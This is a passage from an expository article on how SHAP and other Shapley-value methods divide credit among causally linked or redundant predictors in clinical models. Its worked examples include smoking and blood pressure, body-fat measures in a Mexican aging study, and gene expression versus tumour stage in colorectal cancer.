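All four rows add up to 1.2. The marginal share of smoking equals its direct effect, and the asymmetric share equals its total effect. The causal share is the average of the two, since smoking comes before blood pressure in one order and after it in the other. The conditional share is slightly lower than the causal share because observing high blood pressure already gives some information about smoking.

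For the first model, f = x, the causal and conditional methods give the same pair of values (0.3 and 0.7), because the model ignores smoking and so gives the same output whatever smoking value is filled in.

### Identical data from different causal graphs

To calculate the marginal and conditional shares in the first model, one needs only the model itself and the fact that patients with a = 1 have an average blood pressure of 0.6. That fact does not reveal which variable causes which. Heskes and colleagues compare four causal graphs that would produce the same data:

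- In a chain, A causes X, as smoking raises blood pressure.
- In a fork, X causes A. For example, A could be damage to the blood vessels of the retina, which high blood pressure can cause.
- With a hidden common cause, an unrecorded variable affects both. For example, A could be the amount of sodium in the urine, if a salty diet raises both sodium and blood pressure.
- In a cycle, A and X affect each other. Heskes and colleagues give obesity and sleep apnoea as an example.

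Suppose the association is 0.6 in each case, the model is f = x, and the patient again has a = 1 and x = 1. The table gives A's share, and X's share is always 1 minus that. The first row shows how much the score would change if someone could set A to 1.

| | Chain | Fork | Hidden common cause | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of setting A to 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Marginal SHAP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
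| Conditional SHAP | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Causal Shapley values | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

Only three patterns of credit occur, and Bucur, a co-author of the paper, shows which method produces each one in the slides *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values*. In the "direct" pattern, X, the predictor that the model uses, gets all the credit (0 for A and 1 for X). In the "evenly split" pattern, A and X share the indirect effect equally (0.3 for A and 0.7 for X). In the "root cause" pattern, the upstream cause A gets the whole indirect effect (0.6 for A and 0.4 for X). More generally, if the model is f = βx and the association between A and X is α, A gets 0, ½αβa or αβa, respectively, and X gets the rest of βx.

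Marginal and conditional SHAP each give the same value across the table because neither uses the causal graph. Marginal SHAP happens to match the effect of an intervention for the retina and urinary sodium, but not for smoking. Conditional SHAP gives urinary sodium a share of 0.3, although lowering the sodium in someone's urine would not itself lower the score. For smoking, the same 0.3 is only half the effect of an intervention. A reader with only the chart can't tell which of these errors it contains.

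A larger study would estimate the association of 0.6 more precisely, but its data would still fit all four graphs. Data on additional variables can sometimes settle the direction of an arrow. *Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses an algorithm that looks for such evidence, then weights the SHAP values by the estimated causal effects. With only two variables, the data contain no such evidence, so the direction has to come from medical knowledge.

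If that knowledge is wrong, the causal methods reproduce the mistake. A researcher who assumed that urinary sodium raises blood pressure would get a causal share of 0.3 and an asymmetric share of 0.6 for sodium, although its true effect is 0. Ter-Minassian and colleagues warn that these methods may force explanations to fit the assumed causal flow.

Heskes and colleagues also object that marginal SHAP ignores what is normal for a given person or situation. They illustrate this with real data, using a model of daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. Two days in 2012, one in October and one in December, had nearly the same temperature (about 13 °C) and nearly the same predicted number of rentals (6,117 and 6,241). Marginal SHAP explained both predictions almost entirely by temperature, although 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December. The asymmetric values gave most of the credit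 to the season, and the causal values gave credit to both season and temperature.

In the first model, marginal SHAP also gives identical values to two patients whose blood pressure is 1, even if one has a smoking exposure of 1 and the other −1. Both get 0 for smoking and 1 for blood pressure. The causal shares are 0.3 for smoking and 0.7 for blood pressure in the heavier smoker, and −0.3 and 1.3 in the lighter one. The lighter smoker's high blood pressure is more unexpected and more likely to have some other cause. A doctor might want to investigate that patient further, but a marginal SHAP chart would not show the difference between the two.

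### When the intermediate variable outranks the cause

Ma and Tourani (2020), in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, prove a general version of the smoking result, but for a different game. The earnings in their game are a measure of predictive performance over a whole population, not one patient's prediction. One such measure is the proportion of patients that the best possible model classifies correctly using only a given set of predictors.

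Their Theorem 7 concerns two predictors, such as smoking and blood pressure. Suppose smoking gives no further information about the outcome once blood pressure is known, while blood pressure still gives some once smoking is known. Then blood pressure has the larger Shapley value. (The inequality in the published theorem has the same symbol on both sides by mistake, but the proof makes the direction clear.)

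With two predictors, the proof takes a few lines. Write m for the performance achieved with a set of predictors. The Shapley values are

φ(A) = ½ × m(A) + ½ × [m(A, X) − m(X)]

φ(X) = ½ × m(X) + ½ × [m(A, X) − m(A)]

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives φ(X) − φ(A) = m(X) − m(A). Smoking adds nothing once blood pressure is known, so m(X) = m(A, X). Blood pressure still adds something once smoking is known, so m(A, X) > m(A). Therefore m(X) > m(A), and blood pressure gets the larger share.

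Suppose blood pressure explains 50% of the variation in the outcome. In the chain, smoking alone explains 0.6² × 50% = 18%, and the two together still explain 50%. Smoking is credited with half of the 18%, or 9 percentage points, and blood pressure with the other 41.

With more than two predictors, the proof also requires that smoking add no predictive information beyond blood pressure, whichever of the other predictors are also known. This condition can fail when one of them is a collider, such as a hospital admission that both smoking and kidney disease make more likely.

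The theorem doesn't extend to single patients. In the first model, conditional SHAP gives a patient with a = 2 and x = 1 a share of 0.6 for smoking and 0.4 for blood pressure, so smoking outranks the intermediate variable. This would not happen in Ma and Tourani's game.

Ma and Tourani also show that the individual steps of the calculation contain information that the average does not. Smoking's step is positive when smoking comes first and zero when blood pressure comes before it. A single zero step shows that no arrow directly connects a predictor and the outcome, provided that the independences in the data come from the causal graph and not from effects that happen to cancel. Published SHAP charts show only the averages, in which a small direct cause and a large indirect one can look the same.

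Predictors closer to the outcome do not always rank higher, so a reader cannot use the ranking to work out which predictors are closer. Ma and Tourani prove this in Theorem 9 with an example in which an indirect cause, C, outranks both of the direct causes together. C takes one of four values with equal probability. The direct causes, P and Q, are yes/no variables, and each value of C makes a different combination of them very likely. The probability of the outcome is 90% if P and Q are both present or both absent, and 5% or 15% if only one is present.

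| Known predictors | Proportion of outcomes predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| P only, or Q only | 0.525 |
| C only | 0.82 |
| C and one of P and Q | 0.86 |
| P and Q, with or without C | 0.90 |

(The paper prints 0.0525 for P or Q alone, but its Shapley values follow from 0.525.) P alone is almost useless because the outcome depends on whether P and Q match, while C indicates the likely values of both. C therefore has a Shapley value of 0.219, more than the 0.181 that P and Q have together (0.090 each), even though C adds nothing once P and Q are known.

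This doesn't contradict Theorem 7, because neither P nor Q alone carries all of C's information, whereas the single intermediate variable in the smoking example did. An upstream cause can therefore rank last or first, depending on how its effect is spread over the intermediate variables and how these combine. In another of Ma and Tourani's examples, a variable that is neither a cause nor an effect of the outcome ranks first, a result that depends on overlap between predictors.

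### Faithful to the model or faithful to the data

In the smoking example, the methods above gave shares of 0, 0.3 and 0.6, and researchers disagree about which share a user should want.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend marginal SHAP, and thus the zero credit it gives the cause. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the model, and argue that an explanation of the model concerns only the numbers. In their example, two yes/no predictors always have the same value, and the model uses only the first. For a person who has both, conditional SHAP gives each predictor 0.25, even though changing the second cannot alter the output. Marginal SHAP gives the first 0.5 and the second 0.

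Chen and colleagues show the same effect with health survey data from 25,535 people. Their linear model predicted death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not in the model, but conditional SHAP assigned credit to it. Janzing and colleagues would call this an error. Chen and colleagues think it could be useful, because it can reveal that a model relies indirectly on a characteristic its developers deliberately excluded.

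Basu (2020), in *On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability*, describes the disagreement as the difference between asking why a model predicted that a person has lung cancer and asking what caused the model to make that prediction. In one example, a gene makes people more likely to smoke, smoking causes cancer, and the model uses only smoking. Marginal SHAP answers the first question and gives the gene zero credit. An answer to the second has to include the gene, because it is part of the reason the person smokes.

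Chen and colleagues tested the two versions on tasks with different aims. In the first, they trained a model on loan records to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's predictors by SHAP value, then replaced the predictors with their population averages one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. The test's design makes this result likely, because the test measures changes in the model's output, and changing an input that the model ignores does nothing.

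The second task used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model was fitted with Lasso, a regression method that tends to keep one of several correlated predictors and drop the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it gave credit to relevant genes that Lasso had dropped. This supports using conditional SHAP to find causes among correlated predictors. But all 40 genes acted directly on the simulated response, so the experiment doesn't show whether conditional SHAP can find causes that act through an intermediate variable.

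Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, ran a more direct test for upstream causes. They simulated data from known causal graphs, fitted a Lasso model, and compared each method's ranking of predictors with the true effects of intervening on them. For predictors at the start of the graph, causal Shapley values came close to the correct ranking, and conditional SHAP fell far short. Their own method, which works for models with smoothly varying outputs and is much faster to compute, did slightly better than causal Shapley values. But the causal methods were given the exact equations that generated the data, which no clinical researcher has. When they removed or reversed arrows in the graph, their method's results got worse. They also say that the method isn't meant for finding faults in a model.

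Even when the causal graph is correct, researchers disagree about which variable should rank first. Michiels and colleagues count it as a success when the upstream cause ranks first. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, instead require the direct cause to outrank the indirect one in a chain like the one from smoking to blood pressure to disease. Causal Shapley values fail this requirement in their example. They also object that all SHAP methods explain how far a prediction lies from the population average, while someone assigning responsibility wants to know why a particular outcome happened. Their alternative needs a complete model of how the data arise, not just a causal graph.

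For clinical use, Ter-Minassian and colleagues recommend choosing the SHAP version to suit the question. Marginal SHAP is useful for checking whether a model responds directly to a characteristic such as sex or ethnicity, although a share of zero doesn't prove that it never does. For justifying a decision about a patient, they prefer the causal versions, but only if doctors know enough to draw the causal graph and the model predicts well. Conditional SHAP also needs a model that predicts well. Every version explains the model's output, so if the model hasn't learned how blood pressure relates to disease, no way of filling in the unknown predictors can recover that relation.

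A reader can make this choice only if the paper names its method. The review *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that authors always state which value function they used.

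## Several measures of body fat in one model: credit divided among redundant predictors

A predictor can lose credit to an intermediate variable, as smoking did to blood pressure, or to other measures of the same thing. Body fat is a common example, because researchers often record body mass index (BMI), waist circumference and several ratios for the same person. Mondaca Urrutia, Yáñez-Sepúlveda and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Functional Deficit from Anthropometric and Cardiometabolic Biomarkers*, put all of these into one model and examined how far they could trust the SHAP ranking.

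The data came from the Mexican Health and Aging Study, whose staff measured people at home in four Mexican states in 2012. The 1,961 participants were 62 years old on average. Participants had a functional deficit if they walked slower than 0.8 metres per second, had a weak grip, or could not stand on one leg for ten seconds, and 79% had a deficit. The 20 predictors were age, sex, seven body measurements, four blood-pressure measures, five blood tests and two products (BMI × age, and waist-height ratio × systolic pressure).

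Many of these predictors are linked by arithmetic. BMI is weight divided by the square of height. The waist-hip and waist-height ratios come from measurements that are also in the model, and pulse pressure is systolic minus diastolic pressure.

Logistic regression predicted as well as any of the nine methods the researchers compared, with an AUROC of 0.751. They fitted it with a penalty on large coefficients, and the accuracy of the predicted probabilities hardly changed when they varied the penalty's strength over several orders of magnitude. The data therefore supported many models that predicted equally well but divided the credit differently among correlated predictors.

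### The arithmetic of identical predictors

Suppose two predictors, x1 and x2, always have the same value. Both average 0 across patients, and one patient has a value of 1 on both. For any patient, the four models below make the same prediction.

| Model | Prediction | Marginal SHAP (x1, x2) | Conditional SHAP (x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = x1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| f = x2 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
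| f = (x1 + x2)/2 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| f = 10 × x1 − 9 × x2 | 1 | 10, −9 | 0.5, 0.5 |

In a linear model, a predictor's marginal SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between the patient's value and the average, so it depends on how the fitting method divided the weight between the redundant predictors. Conditional SHAP gives each predictor 0.5 in all four models, because whichever predictor is added first contributes 1, the other then contributes 0, and SHAP averages over both orders.

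Models like the last one do occur in practice, because weakly penalised regressions tend to produce large coefficients that offset each other. A SHAP chart of that model would put both predictors at the top, one apparently harmful and the other apparently protective, so redundancy can inflate credit as well as dilute it.

In the Mexican study, mean systolic pressure was 138.4 mmHg and mean diastolic pressure was 78.9, so mean pulse pressure was 59.5. Suppose one model adds 0.01 × pulse pressure to the log-odds, and another adds 0.01 × systolic pressure and subtracts 0.01 × diastolic pressure. These are the same model written in two ways. For a patient with a blood pressure of 150/90, the first gives pulse pressure a share of 0.005, while the second gives systolic pressure +0.116 and diastolic pressure −0.111. A doctor reading the first chart would conclude that this patient's blood pressure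 hardly matters to the model, but a doctor reading the second might worry about the systolic value.

When a model includes four identical measures of body fat, conditional SHAP gives each a quarter of the credit whatever their coefficients are, and marginal SHAP does so if the coefficients are equal. Suppose body fat contributes a total of 1 to a patient's prediction, and cholesterol, which is unrelated to body fat, contributes 0.4. Each measure of body fat then receives only 0.25, so cholesterol ranks first. If the developer deleted three of the four measures and refitted the model, the predictions would not change, but body fat would rank first with 1.

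Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, derive the same dilution for a version of the Shapley value that divides predictive accuracy over a population among the predictors. A predictor with coefficient β and variance 1 has an importance of β² by itself, but β²/d when the model contains d identical copies. A user who sees a value close to zero may conclude that the outcome does not depend on the predictor, even if β is large.

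*Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) goes further and argues that estimating the importance of one variable among perfectly correlated ones should be impossible, so an infinitely long confidence interval would be appropriate. A SHAP bar chart shows a finite importance for each variable even in this case.

### How the fitting method divides the weight

Ridge regression, lasso and boosted trees distribute weight differently among redundant predictors. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared coefficients. For the models in the table, that sum is 1 for f = x1, 0.5 for the even split and 181 for the model with coefficients of 10 and −9. Ridge regression therefore favours the even split.

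Lasso penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which is 1 for both f = x1 and the even split, so the penalty doesn't favour either when the predictors are identical. Real measurements always differ slightly, and lasso then tends to keep whichever predicts a little better in that sample and set the other coefficients to zero. A few different patients in the data could change which one it keeps.

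In *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) describe a tendency of boosted trees that they call first-mover bias. If the first tree splits patients by waist circumference, it removes some of the information that waist and BMI share from the errors that later trees correct. Both measures become less useful for the next tree, but according to the paper the remaining errors slightly favour the one already used. Over many trees, credit concentrates on that predictor, even if it won the first split by a negligible margin.

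In simulated data with groups of five correlated predictors that contributed equally to the outcome, adding trees to a single model increased the share of credit going to the leading predictor in a group. Averaging SHAP values over independently trained models with the same total number of trees kept that share flat. Training a bigger model made the ranking of predictors less repeatable, contrary to what a developer might expect.

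The Wisconsin breast cancer data contain 30 measurements of cells from biopsies, including radius, perimeter and area, and 21 pairs of measurements have correlations above 0.9. The researchers repeated the usual workflow of tuning, choosing the best model and ranking by SHAP, changing only the random seeds. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.38, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones. Averaging over varied, independently trained models raised it to 0.93, and averaging over models trained with different seeds raised it to about 0.86. The patients were the same in every run, so the rankings differed only because of arbitrary choices in training.

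Random forests train their trees independently, often on random subsets of the predictors, so credit tends to even out between redundant predictors as the number of trees grows. In *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads compare methods by the ratio of the favoured predictor's credit to that of an equally useful one. The ratio is infinite for lasso, because the other predictor gets no credit. For boosted trees they derive a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the predictors, which is about 5 when ρ is 0.9. Their experiments suggest a smaller ratio in practice, because each tree captures only part of the available information.

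The same paper proves that no ranking of correlated predictors can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking matches the model it explains, a stable one does not change when the model is retrained, and a complete one puts every pair of predictors in order. Suppose one model relies more on BMI and an equally accurate one relies more on waist circumference. A ranking that stays the same for both models must either mismatch one of them or leave the two predictors tied. In a survey of 77 public data sets, the researchers found unstable rankings in 68%.

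Averaging SHAP values over retrained models leaves redundant predictors tied. This makes the ranking a more trustworthy description of the data, but the credit is still divided. Four interchangeable measures of body fat would each consistently receive a quarter of it.

### What the body-fat study found

Mondaca Urrutia and colleagues explained a strongly penalised ridge model because ridge spreads credit among correlated predictors, and a weaker penalty would have allowed large offsetting coefficients. They set C, the inverse of the penalty's strength, to 0.01, which gave the strongest penalty that kept the error within one standard error of the minimum. This model's AUROC was 0.749, practically the same as before.

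Age ranked first, with an average absolute SHAP value of 0.301 on the log-odds scale, followed by sex (0.186), height (0.165), weight (0.150) and BMI × age (0.143). BMI ranked 12th of 20, with 0.043. The researchers refitted the model to 1,000 random resamples of the participants. Age came first almost every time, whereas the 95% interval for BMI's rank ran from 8th to 20th. A chart without that interval would have made BMI's rank look more precise than it was.

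BMI's credit was also divided, because the model included weight and height, from which BMI is calculated, and the product of BMI and age. A reader who looked only at the bar labelled "BMI" would miss any reliance on body size through the other three predictors.

Because of this problem, Mondaca Urrutia and colleagues tested the body-fat indices separately, adding each one to a model containing only age and sex and measuring how much the AUROC improved.

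| Added to age and sex | AUROC | Gain (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.734 | |
| BMI | 0.737 | 0.004 (−0.002 to 0.010) |
| Waist circumference | 0.739 | 0.005 (−0.003 to 0.013) |
| Waist-hip ratio | 0.739 | 0.006 (−0.004 to 0.015) |
| Waist-height ratio | 0.744 | 0.011 (0.000 to 0.021) |
| All seven body measurements | 0.750 | 0.016 (0.001 to 0.030) |

None of the gains from a single index was statistically significant. The researchers had expected measures of abdominal fat to matter more than BMI, but concluded that the data only weakly supported this. Even the waist-height ratio's lead may come partly from height, which was among the strongest predictors in the SHAP ranking but gives little information about body fat.

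In the separate tests, BMI did not noticeably improve the prediction when it was the only body measurement in the model, so in these participants it seems to carry little predictive information beyond age and sex. The ranking alone could not show this, because BMI could also have ranked low if SHAP had assigned its credit to the other measurements.

This still does not settle whether excess weight harms mobility. The researchers measured everyone only once, and an illness that weakens people may also make them lose weight, which would hide a harmful effect of obesity. The AUROC is also poorly suited to this question because it measures how well a model ranks people by risk, not how much a person's risk would change if their weight did.

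### A proxy that outranks the causes

In the examples so far, the redundant predictors measured the same thing. A predictor can also be redundant because it summarises several causes, and it may then receive more credit than any one of them. Ma and Tourani prove this in their Theorem 8, using the game that divides a measure of population-wide accuracy among the predictors.

Three independent causes, A, B and C, each raise the outcome T. They also raise another variable, S, which has no effect on T and is not affected by it. As a medical illustration, A, B and C could be three exposures that narrow arteries throughout the body, T the narrowing of the heart's arteries, and S the narrowing of the arteries in the legs. The equations are

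T = A + B + C + noise

S = A + B + C + noise

The three causes and both noise terms each have a variance of 4, and the noise terms are independent of each other. T therefore has a variance of 16, and each cause alone explains 4/16, or 25%, of it. S alone explains 56% because it reflects all three causes. S explains no further variation in T once A, B and C are all in the model.

To calculate the Shapley value of S, one averages what it adds in each position.

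| Predictors already in the model | Explained without S | Explained with S | Added by S |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.563 | 0.563 |
| One cause | 0.250 | 0.583 | 0.333 |
| Two causes | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| Three causes | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0 |

S is equally likely to be in each position, so its share is the average of the last column, 0.255. The total is 0.750, which leaves 0.495 for the three causes, or 0.165 each. S ranks first, although it neither causes the outcome nor results from it.

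Ordinary SHAP charts explain a single fitted model, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. The best possible model here is f = A + B + C, and marginal SHAP gives S zero credit in that model. But suppose a developer standardises the four predictors and fits a ridge regression that minimises the average squared error plus the sum of the squared coefficients. The coefficients are then about 0.92 for S and 0.77 for each cause, so marginal SHAP ranks S first too. The squared correlation between the predictions and the outcome falls only from 0.75 to 0.72. With half the penalty, all four coefficients would be equal.

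Strong penalties stabilise the division of credit among measures of the same thing, but they also move credit from causes to variables that are merely correlated with them. The body-fat study did not discuss this drawback.

### Advertising that does nothing

The SHAP documentation contains a worked example of such a proxy. Dillon and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription product and trained XGBoost to predict who would renew. Advertising was among the three most important predictors, and higher spending went with higher predicted renewal, although advertising had no effect in the simulation. The simulated company spent more on customers who used the product heavily or had recently upgraded, and those customers were more likely to renew anyway.

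XGBoost penalises complexity, so it favours one predictor that summarises several others. The authors point out that this result doesn't look suspicious. A manager would find it plausible that advertising works, and might discover the mistake only after paying for more of it.

They suggest two checks. The first adds a tree diagram beside the SHAP bar chart to join predictors that carry overlapping information about the outcome. In the simulation, advertising joined closely with usage and recent upgrades. The state of the regional economy, which was independent of the other predictors, joined last, and its SHAP values did match its true effect. The diagram shows which predictors overlap but not why.

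The second check is double machine learning, a method for estimating the effect of one variable in three steps:

1. Train a model to predict advertising from the other predictors.
2. Train a model to predict renewal from the same predictors.
3. Test whether the part of advertising that the first model could not predict is related to the part of renewal that the second could not predict.

If advertising worked, customers who received more of it than expected should have renewed more often than expected. The method found no evidence of this (P = 0.85). It succeeded because the data included everything that influenced both advertising and renewal. Discounts in the simulation depended on how much the customer needed the product, which was not recorded. The method therefore estimated a large negative effect for discounts, when the true effect was slightly positive.

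As with regression tables, the causal graph determines which other predictors belong in such a check. Dillon and colleagues consider it safer, when in doubt, to adjust for a redundant predictor than to leave it out, because adjusting tends to hide real effects rather than create false ones. That is reasonable for a company deciding whether to spend money, but a hidden effect is the more worrying error for a clinician judging whether a low-ranked predictor is harmless.

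Double machine learning would fail for BMI in the Mexican study. It relies on variation in a predictor that the other predictors cannot explain, and BMI has none because it is calculated from weight and height. A researcher would first have to decide which measurements to leave out.

### A ranking described as invulnerable

Some clinical authors believe that SHAP solves the problem of correlated predictors. In *Predicting Low Birth Weight in Big Cities in the United States*, Treister-Goltzman (2025) used 33 characteristics of 35 cities, recorded over 13 years, to predict the percentage of babies born weighing less than 2,500 grams. Treister-Goltzman acknowledges that many of the characteristics, such as poverty and crime, could be highly correlated, but describes the ranking of predictors as "invulnerable to possible multicollinearity" (strong correlation among predictors).

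The paper gives two reasons, that SHAP averages over all the orders in which predictors can join the model and that the SHAP values add up to the prediction, but neither solves the problem of redundant predictors. The averaging takes place after the model has been fitted, and in the model f = x1 the unused copy x2 receives a marginal share of zero in every order. The fixed sum doesn't determine how credit is split between x1 and x2, because (1, 0), (0, 1) and (10, −9) all have the same sum. The paper also says that the averaging controls for interactions between variables, but interaction is different from correlation. Two predictors interact when the effect of one on the model's output depends on the value of the other, and they are correlated when their values tend to occur together in the data.

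Verdinelli and Wasserman report that some statisticians recommended Shapley values for correlated predictors because an older measure, the loss of accuracy when one predictor is removed, is zero for both members of an identical pair. Shapley values for predictive accuracy are positive and equal for both. Verdinelli and Wasserman accept this but doubt that it solves the problem, since the value still shrinks with every further copy.

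The birth-weight results contain evidence of this instability. Four models predicted about equally well, explaining between 79% and 82% of the variation in the test data. One used only four predictors: single-parent families, chlamydia infections, violent crime and days of hazardous air. Poverty, racial segregation and prenatal care were among the most influential predictors in the other three models, but they received no credit in this one because it did not include them.

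Treister-Goltzman gives more weight to predictors that recur across models, which is a sensible precaution against the quirks of one algorithm. This can't detect a proxy, however, because all four models were trained on data from the same cities and could all rely on the same stand-in for poverty. The paper proposes interventions based on the influential predictors, including chlamydia screening, payments to encourage prenatal visits and support for single-parent families. Other studies link several of these factors to low birth weight, so the proposals may well be good, but the ranking adds little to the case for them.

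Other medical authors are more careful. Wang and colleagues warn that SHAP can divide credit arbitrarily between systolic and mean arterial pressure, or between creatinine and the filtration rate calculated from it. *Machine learning-based early detection of abnormal heart rate in critically ill patients* includes a table of correlations among its predictors so that readers can see which vital signs might be sharing credit.

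### Adding up, grouping and testing one at a time

The simplest remedy is to add up the SHAP values of related predictors. Mondaca Urrutia and colleagues did this for each participant and then averaged the absolute values of the totals. The averages were 0.317 for age and sex together, 0.272 for the seven body measurements, 0.195 for the two products, 0.152 for the blood tests and 0.105 for the blood-pressure measures. The figure for the body measurements is lower than the sum of the averages for height and weight alone (0.315), because one person's SHAP values can have opposite signs and cancel.

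In a linear model, such a total does not depend on how the credit is split within the group. In the table of identical predictors, the two marginal shares add up to 1 in every row. The total does depend on which predictors the researcher puts in the group. This study groups BMI × age with the product terms, so the total for body measurements leaves out any reliance on BMI that the model expressed through that term. The total also includes height, so it doesn't measure the importance of body fat.

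With conditional SHAP, summing the values of redundant predictors afterwards can also overstate the group's share. In the smoking example, adding a measure of arterial stiffness cut smoking's share from 0.3 to 0.2. Recording the same blood pressure twice does the same, so the two readings together receive 0.8 instead of 0.7, although they contain no more information than one. Treating the readings as a single predictor when calculating the SHAP values avoids this.

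Liu and Ungar (2021), in *Towards Cotenable and Causal Shapley Feature Explanations*, recommend using medical knowledge to group predictors before calculating Shapley values. They predicted survival with random forests trained on NHANES I, a 1970s health survey of the US population. When the model received systolic pressure, diastolic pressure and pulse pressure separately, all three ranked below a poverty index. When pulse pressure was the only blood-pressure measure in the model, it ranked third. When they combined the three into a single blood-pressure score, it ranked behind only age and sex.

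Their reason is partly practical. A doctor who prescribes a diuretic lowers blood pressure in general, so the importance of diastolic pressure with systolic pressure held fixed is of little use. This reason applies less well to their "cardiovascular risk" group, which combines BMI, cholesterol and race. No treatment acts on all three, and none acts on race.

Combining measurements into one score can also lose information. Liu and Ungar standardised the measurements in a group and added them, which assumes that they all relate to the outcome in the same direction. In the Mexican study, people with a functional deficit had higher systolic pressure than the others (139.1 against 135.8 mmHg) but lower diastolic pressure (78.5 against 80.5). Mean arterial pressure, which averages the two with more weight on the diastolic, was almost the same in both groups, while pulse pressure, the difference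 between them, differed by 5.3 mmHg. A researcher who had added systolic and diastolic pressure together would have concluded that blood pressure was unrelated to mobility. The link may be due to age, which often widens the gap between the two pressures, but the score would still have hidden it.

Testing one measure at a time avoids both the boundary and the score. The researcher adds each measure to a small model instead of removing it from the full one, because removing any one of four identical measures changes nothing, which makes all four look worthless. Adding any one of them to a model with age and sex yields the whole gain. *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning* (Vowels, 2022) similarly recommends, for exploratory research, measuring how much information each predictor gives about the outcome by itself. The recommendation follows simulations in which predictors strongly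 related to the outcome appeared unimportant in SHAP and other rankings.

A measure tested this way no longer loses credit to its near-duplicates, but it gains credit for the effects of other factors correlated with it. In the simulated company, advertising tested alone would have looked effective because heavy users received more of it. The body-fat study added age and sex to every model, which removes the two most obvious sources of this error but leaves others, such as illness, smoking and poverty.

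## Genes and tumour stage in colorectal cancer

Measures of body fat overlap because they measure the same thing, whereas a tumour's genes and its stage can overlap because gene activity affects how the tumour grows and therefore how far it has spread, which the stage records. *Asymmetric Shapley values to quantify the importance of genes in clinico-genomic applications* (Goedhart, van de Wiel and colleagues, 2026) examines this overlap in people with colorectal cancer. It measures how much genes contribute to predicting a relapse in three ways, with results ranging from 0.023 to 0.173 on the same scale.

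### The patients and the model

The data covered 845 patients, of whom 253 relapsed or died during follow-up. The model predicted relapse-free survival, the time until relapse or death. Stage runs from I, where the tumour is confined to the bowel wall, to IV, where the cancer has reached distant organs. Most patients were in stage II (423) or stage III (308), with 56 in stage I and 58 in stage IV.

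"Genes" here means gene expression, the activity of each gene in a sample of the tumour, and not the DNA that a person inherits. The model received it in three forms:

- the expression of the 500 genes that varied most between patients (all 21,292 genes gave very similar results)
- the consensus molecular subtype, a standard classification of colorectal tumours into four groups by gene expression
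- a predicted stage, meaning the probability of each stage as estimated from the expression values by a separate random forest

The other predictors were the actual stage, age, sex, and whether the tumour was on the left or right side of the bowel.

The researchers trained their models on 676 patients and tested them on the other 169. Their main model, blockForest, is a random forest with separate settings for the many expression values and the few remaining predictors. They judged it by the C-index, which is how often the model gave the higher risk to the patient who relapsed first, among pairs where it is clear who did. Chance would give a C-index of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. The blockForest model reached 0.754.

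### Leaving the genes out

Clinical researchers often measure the value of a gene test by refitting the model without it. Without gene information, blockForest had a C-index of 0.731, so the genes seemed to add only 0.023. In an earlier comparison in the same patients, genes also seemed to add little. A standard survival model with clinical predictors reached 0.72, and a ridge regression that also had all 21,292 genes reached 0.73.

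Statisticians call this test leave-one-covariate-out. If v is a model's performance with a given set of predictors, the test measures

importance of genes = v(all predictors) − v(all predictors except genes)

The difference measures only what the genes add to the other predictors. Removing the genes does not remove the information they share with stage, because stage is still in the model.

Verdinelli and Wasserman show that, in the linear case, leaving out a predictor with coefficient β increases the average squared error by β² times the part of the predictor's variance that the other predictors can't explain. A predictor with a large coefficient therefore gets an importance score close to zero if the others nearly determine it.

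A simulation by Goedhart's team, with one gene G and a continuous disease stage D, shows how large this understatement can be. The outcome is

outcome = G + C + 2 × D² + noise

Here C is an unrelated predictor, and all the variables have a variance of 1. Two-thirds of the variation in stage comes from the gene. The model also receives a predictor that is correlated with stage but has no effect of its own. Under these equations, the best model with the gene alone would explain 41% of the variation in the outcome. The best model with every predictor would explain 91%, and without the gene it would still explain 89%. The gene looks important by itself but nearly worthless when removed from the full model, although its effect on the outcome is the same in both calculations.

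The other predictors explain 77% of the gene's variance, leaving 0.23 unexplained. Because the gene's direct coefficient is 1, omitting the gene adds 0.23 to the squared error, which is small compared with the outcome's total variance of 11. Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest dividing this increase by the unexplained variance, which gives 0.23/0.23 = 1, the square of the coefficient. This corrects for the overlap between predictors but measures only the direct effect, so it leaves out any effect the gene has through tumour stage.

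Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (2025), in *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*, distinguish a predictor's importance to a given model from its importance to the prediction task. Shuffling the predictor's values among patients without refitting the model can measure the first. The leave-one-out score, which is the accuracy lost when the model is refitted without the predictor, measures the second. In a linear model, the accuracy lost by shuffling depends on the predictor's coefficient and variance, however strongly it correlates with the other predictors, but the leave-one-out score shrinks steadily as that correlation grows. A model can therefore rely heavily on a predictor that could be left out with little loss of accuracy.

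### Dividing the C-index among the predictors

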